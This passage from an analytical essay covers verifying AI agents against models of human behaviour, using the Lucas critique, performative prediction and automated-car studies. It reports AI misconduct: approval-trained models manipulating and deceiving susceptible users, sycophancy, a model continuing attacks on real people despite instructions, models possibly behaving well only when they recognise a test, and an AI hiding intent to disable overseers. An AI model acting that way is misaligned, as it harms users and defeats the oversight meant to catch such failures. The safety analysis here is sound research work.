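The second premise is doubtful for any plan that allows several attempts. Suppose a fraudulent AI emails 10,000 people, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of being deceived. The AI will almost certainly deceive at least one of them, even though it can't predict which. A verifier who wants to show that the email harms nobody has to be right about all 10,000.

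An agent can also correct its plan as it goes. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studied language models that act in a simulated household and imagine the result of each action before choosing one. Two thirds of the objects that one model imagined finding weren't there, yet imagining raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. With the true results instead of imagined ones, it succeeded 88.8% of the time. A note that only repeated what the model had already seen produced two thirds of the gain, so most of the gain didn't come from foresight. These tasks involved objects, not people, but they show that an agent can often succeed even when it predicts badly.

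This objection is weaker for plans that allow only one attempt. An AI that meant to disable its overseers might have to hide its intention until it acted, and a single wrong guess about a suspicious engineer could expose it. To succeed reliably, the AI would need either very good predictions or a plan that worked however the engineer reacted. In the second case, it would have done what a verifier tries to do, which supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument.

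The third premise has a similar difficulty. A planner can choose the situations it finds easiest to predict, perhaps by attacking computers and avoiding people, but a verifier has to cover whatever the system might do. Supporters can answer that the verifier could also limit the situations it has to cover, by blocking every action whose consequences the model can't predict. That would make the proof easier, but it would rule out much of what a conversational agent is for.

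The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A shopkeeper with 30 years' experience may know at once which customers will give up, but be unable to explain how they know. An AI's knowledge could be just as hard to explain, because it is spread across billions of numbers. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly criticises Centaur for predicting behaviour without proposing a mechanism behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues' own doubts about interpretable models of people support this objection. Testing an opaque model would still be useful, but it would give only statistical evidence about the tested cases, and no proof about the others. If the knowledge exists only inside the dangerous AI, people would get it too late to verify that AI safely, unless they had some other reason to trust its answers.

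Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. But some approaches need fewer assumptions than others. The proof of P1, the refund limit, needs none about how customers behave.

### Results that would change the debate

The most useful experiment would test the envelope. A modeller would list the possible customer reactions to each new message before the agent sent it, and researchers would count how often the real customer did something else. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps allows an error rate of 0.26% per step. By the $3/n$ rule, researchers would need about 1,200 messages with no unlisted reaction to support that rate with 95% confidence. The same guarantee over 1,000 steps would require about 58,000.

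The lists would have to be narrow enough to prove something useful, since a list of every imaginable reaction would always pass. Critics should also be allowed to choose some of the messages. If narrow lists passed, it would be hard to maintain that nobody can build a useful over-approximation of human behaviour. If the only lists that passed were too wide to prove P3, supporters would have reason to limit their guarantees to averages or permitted actions.

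A different experiment could test how much foresight a capable agent needs. Researchers could have an agent that reliably helps people through a difficult task, such as an insurance claim, commit to all its messages in advance. If it still succeeded almost as often, and not just because its messages would suit any reply, the result would support the second premise. If its success rate fell sharply, the agent had been relying on feedback.

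To test the fourth premise, one group could extract written rules from an accurate model, and another could use only those rules to predict how new customers react. If the rules predicted as well as the model, a verifier would have something to check. If they did much worse, the model would still contain the knowledge, but it would be of little use in a proof.

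## When people and institutions change in response to the system

A model can predict people accurately before an AI system goes into service and fail afterwards, because people may behave differently once the system is there. Rain doesn't respond to a water tank's drain, but if a shop announces that its refund agent pays small claims without asking for evidence, more people may submit them. The customers are then a reactive environment, and the shop's earlier records describe how they behaved under different rules.

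### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when governments began using large statistical models to compare policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the general form of such a model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is the policy and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The numbers in $\theta$ describe behaviour, such as how much of any extra income people spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, put different policies into the model and compared the results.

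This works only if $\theta$ stays the same when the policy changes, and Lucas argued that it generally won't. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, which in turn depend on the policy. A new policy therefore changes $\theta$ as well as $x_t$.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, the interest rate is 14% and the machine loses 15% of its value in a year. Using it for a year costs $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines to $90 now and in future, and the yearly cost to $26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, because new machines will cost $100 again. The yearly cost is then $17.60, so the saving is about four times as large. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year at a time, with an average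 of five years between credits. Its effect was about 4.5 times what a model that treated the credit as permanent would predict.

Another example is inflation. When prices rise unexpectedly, sellers may mistake the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods, and produce more. In past data, higher inflation therefore goes with higher output. If a government raises inflation permanently to increase output, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

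Lucas accepted that the models of his time forecast well in the short term, but a good forecast under the old policy doesn't test how $\theta$ will respond to a new one. Similarly, a simulator trained on a shop's past conversations may predict next week's customers very well while the agent stays the same, but be wrong about how customers will respond to the new version that the shop wants to verify.

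The argument doesn't show how large the change in behaviour will be. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and tried to test how much behaviour had changed. Anyone verifying an AI system also has to measure how much people and institutions change in response to it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

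Suppose the shop predicts how many days customers take to send a photograph, and includes the figure in its message: "Most customers reply within about $\theta$ days." Customers who read a larger number feel less hurry, so the average time they take is

$$10 + k\theta.$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly they respond to the prediction. The shop first publishes a prediction of 10 days. After each round, it retrains its model on the new replies and publishes the new average.

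| Round | Published figure if $k = 0.5$ | Published figure if $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With $k = 0.5$, the figure settles at 20, because customers who read "20 days" take $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$ days. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20. With $k = 1.2$, each round increases the error, and the figure keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, such as the date claims expire.

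Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Their main theorem gives a condition for reaching such a model. Let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on how far the distribution of outcomes moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. Let $\gamma$ measure how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how quickly its slope can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

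$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For the squared error in the shop's example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $k < 1$. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to settle.

Sometimes no stable prediction exists. If the shop predicts that false claims are rare, it may stop checking, and people then start sending in false ones. If it predicts that they are common, it checks every claim and the false ones stop. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of this form in which retraining alternates between the two predictions forever.

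The shop can therefore validate a model after deployment only in some conditions. With $k = 0.5$, the published figure is within a tenth of a day of 20 after seven rounds of retraining, and further data will confirm it. With $k = 1.2$, each validation prompts an update that makes that validation outdated. The shop could instead stop updating. If it always publishes 10 days, it can measure that customers take 22 and rely on that measurement.

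But even this requires customers to keep responding to the same message in the same way. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues likewise assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This may not hold for people who learn from experience or read reviews. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of methods that learn continually, but it also assumes that the model in use determines the distribution.

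A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the example, the prediction of 20 days is accurate, but customers would have replied sooner if the shop hadn't published it, and more claims may now expire. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case that satisfies the convergence condition but in which retraining converges to the model with the largest prediction error.

Minimising the error directly has a different drawback, which is that it can favour exaggerated scores. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a shop that scores how likely each customer is to pursue a claim and gives more help to those with high scores. Suppose 70% of one group would persist if the score had no influence, and each percentage point by which the score exceeds 50% raises the share who persist by 0.2 points. The stable score is 75%, and 75% of the group then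 persist. The score with the lowest squared error is 83%, but only 77% then persist. The exaggerated score makes the customers more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. For a second group that starts at 30%, the same optimisation lowers the score to 17%, and more of these customers give up.

### Drivers around automated cars

Driving provides some of the best data on how people respond to an automated system. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares how closely drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's automated cars and ahead of nearby cars with human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in 3,172 cut-ins ahead of a human driver. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

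Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably. In either case, a safety margin based on human traffic would not fit the traffic the automated car encounters. However, the closest cut-ins, with less than 5 metres to spare, were less common ahead of Waymo cars (9.1%, compared with 14.4%).

The data don't establish that drivers changed their behaviour because a car was automated. Waymo cars leave more room ahead, which may lead to a different kind of cut-in. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, but if drivers cut in because there is space, a larger buffer may lead to more cut-ins.

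Field experiments offer more control but involve far fewer drivers. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) summarises one in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could recognise it as automated. They were evidently responding to their beliefs about the car as well as to how it moved. In another, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars.

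An apparent adaptation can also have a simpler cause. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 drivers in a simulator and varied the share of automated trucks in the traffic. When that share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, so they seemed to have become more cautious.

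In fact, the drivers had only followed different vehicles. They spent 8% of their following time behind trucks in the first condition and 48% in the second, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks in both. Rates of about 31% behind other vehicles and 5% behind trucks, unchanged between conditions, would produce both totals. Chen and colleagues found no change in gaps behind the same type of vehicle. But each drive lasted only about eight minutes, so the experiment couldn't detect habits that take months to form.

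No large dataset follows drivers over time as automated cars become more common, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Most traffic simulations also leave out how people and automated cars adapt to each other. Passing a test in such a simulation therefore shows only that a car can handle today's drivers.

### Systems that change what people want

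A driver who cuts in more closely has changed behavior but still wants to get home safely. An AI system that talks to people may also change what they want or believe, which would make a specification based on their satisfaction unreliable. If the refund agent must leave customers content, it can do so by paying their valid claims or by persuading them that those claims are invalid.

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences are part of the state, and the AI's actions can change them. The designer must then decide whether to count the preferences the person had at the start, those they have at the end, or some combination. They compared eight answers, and each either allowed some undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

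Another 2024 paper, by Marcus Williams, Carroll and others, tested what happens when developers train language models on users' approval. The users were simulated, and some were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

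Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If a shop reviews 50 random conversations and 2% of its customers are susceptible, the sample has a 36% chance of including none of them. The average rating would not reveal the problem either, because the manipulated customers give high ratings.

These results came from small models and simulated people, but something similar happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. A small number of users had tested the new version before its release and liked it. This shows that optimising for approval can change an AI's behaviour towards real people, though it doesn't show how much their preferences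 changed.

### Systems that recognise a test

The AI system may also respond to being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model had described these people as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated replay of the situation, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person.

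When asked separately, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person if it had the extra information, but it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. After they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Newer Anthropic models did much better in a larger set of simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried the attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

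This uncertainty affects any bound based on tests. Suppose an agent caused no failures in 1,000 runs, but recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 100 runs provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%. Researchers can read a model's reasoning to estimate how often it suspects it is being tested, but the model may not write down every suspicion.

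Even if the customers in a trial perfectly represent all customers, the problem remains because the agent itself behaves differently in a trial. A trial in normal use, indistinguishable from ordinary work, would reduce the problem but expose real people to failures. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Modelling the response

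People who want to verify systems against a world model can reply that the model should include people's responses to the system. Lucas himself proposed that economists should estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule $\lambda$, as a function $\theta(\lambda)$, instead of a fixed $\theta$. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applied the idea to two existing models of the American economy, letting people's expectations adjust to different rates of money growth.

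*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to model how people respond to predictive models. Perdomo and colleagues assume a limit on how far the population can shift. Other researchers model what people want and how hard it is for them to adapt; for example, a loan applicant might close a credit card to improve their score. Assuming a limit suits worst-case proofs like those of Bajcsy and Fisac, whose safe sets already cover every allowed reaction. Modeling what people want suits mechanism design and security games, which depend on people's interests.

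Lucas thought people's responses would be predictable only if they understood the rule, so policymakers must take them "into their confidence". A shop that publishes its refund rules and keeps to them for a year would give customers something definite to respond to, whereas an agent that words every reply differently does not.

Even a published rule may not be enough. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites an argument that Lucas's remedy is open to his own critique. For example, customers who have seen the shop change its rules three times will probably not treat the fourth version as permanent, so a complete model would also have to predict when the shop will change them.

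### Slowing the change and checking again

Those who rely on trials and monitoring, or on user simulators matched to current customers, can try to change the system slowly enough to gather new evidence as it changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a form of retraining that prevents large changes between versions.

Slower updates can stop the error from growing when people react against a prediction, but when $k$ is above 1 they only slow its growth. Suppose the shop moves its published figure only halfway to the new average each time. With $k = 1.2$, the error grows by 10% a round instead of 20%. If people react against the prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road with a forecast traffic jam, $k$ is negative. With $k = -1.2$, full retraining makes the figure swing back and forth with growing errors, while half-steps shrink the error to a tenth of its size each round.

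Lucas called the hope that behaviour would change slowly "both false and misleading". Some responses are immediate, as when people adjust their spending on hearing that a tax is temporary. Institutions can also speed up a response. A consumer website might publish a message that gets the refund agent to pay any claim, and thousands of people could use it the next day.

A smaller release reduces the harm from such surprises, but it can also hide them. Few people will study the weaknesses of an agent that serves 100 customers. In the simulations by Wu and Xiao, information spread very differently in small and large groups. A small trial may therefore measure how people respond to an unfamiliar system and miss how they respond to one that everybody knows.

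If behaviour does change gradually, the shop can renew its guarantee at intervals, as in Ammann's proposal to verify a system for short periods. Let $B$ be the highest dropout rate the guarantee allows, $U$ the upper bound from the latest measurement and $v$ the fastest rate at which dropouts can increase. The guarantee lasts for

$$\frac{B-U}{v}.$$

Suppose the limit is 10%, the latest upper bound is 7.5%, and the rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a week. The guarantee then lasts five weeks, so a new measurement that takes two weeks has to start within three. The maximum weekly rise, $v$, is itself an assumption about behaviour, and a sudden jump in the rate would violate it.

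### Guarantees that don't depend on the response

Action-level guarantees avoid the Lucas critique because they contain no estimate of human behaviour. No matter how customers adapt, the refund agent can't refund them more than they paid. This is a strong argument for proving only what an agent is allowed to do.

People's responses can still affect whether such a guarantee is worth keeping. If the shop automatically pays claims that staff haven't refused within 14 days, some people may send false ones and hope staff are too busy to check them. Honest customers would still be protected, but the shop might no longer be able to afford it. The shop would need evidence about behaviour to decide whether to keep the rule, even though it needed none to prove the rule works.

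### Measuring how fast people adapt

To find out whether adaptation is slow enough, the shop has to separate it from other changes. It could keep one version of its agent unchanged in some randomly chosen towns and human staff in others, and measure dropout rates in both every month. If the gap between the two groups widens, customers are probably adapting to the agent. Comparing towns also captures the effect of what customers tell each other, which comparing individuals could miss. Following Chen and colleagues, the shop should compare similar claims, since a change in the mix of products could look like a change in behaviour.

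The shop can estimate $k$ with a separate experiment. It could tell one random group of customers that most customers reply within 20 days and another that most reply within 22. If the second group takes one day longer on average, $k$ is about 0.5. If reply times have a standard deviation of 10 days, about 800 customers per group would be enough to put the 95% confidence interval for $k$ below 1. The shop would have to repeat the experiment later, because $k$ may change as customers get to know the agent. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) likewise treats shifts caused by a model's own predictions as a separate kind of change that developers need to detect.

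Re-verification works only if the upper confidence limit on the monthly change is small compared with the margin in the guarantee. Sudden jumps need separate evidence. If 60 weeks pass without one, the $3/n$ rule still allows a jump in up to 5% of weeks, or two or three a year. The rule also assumes that future weeks resemble past ones, which could stop being true when a popular website publishes its first article about the agent.
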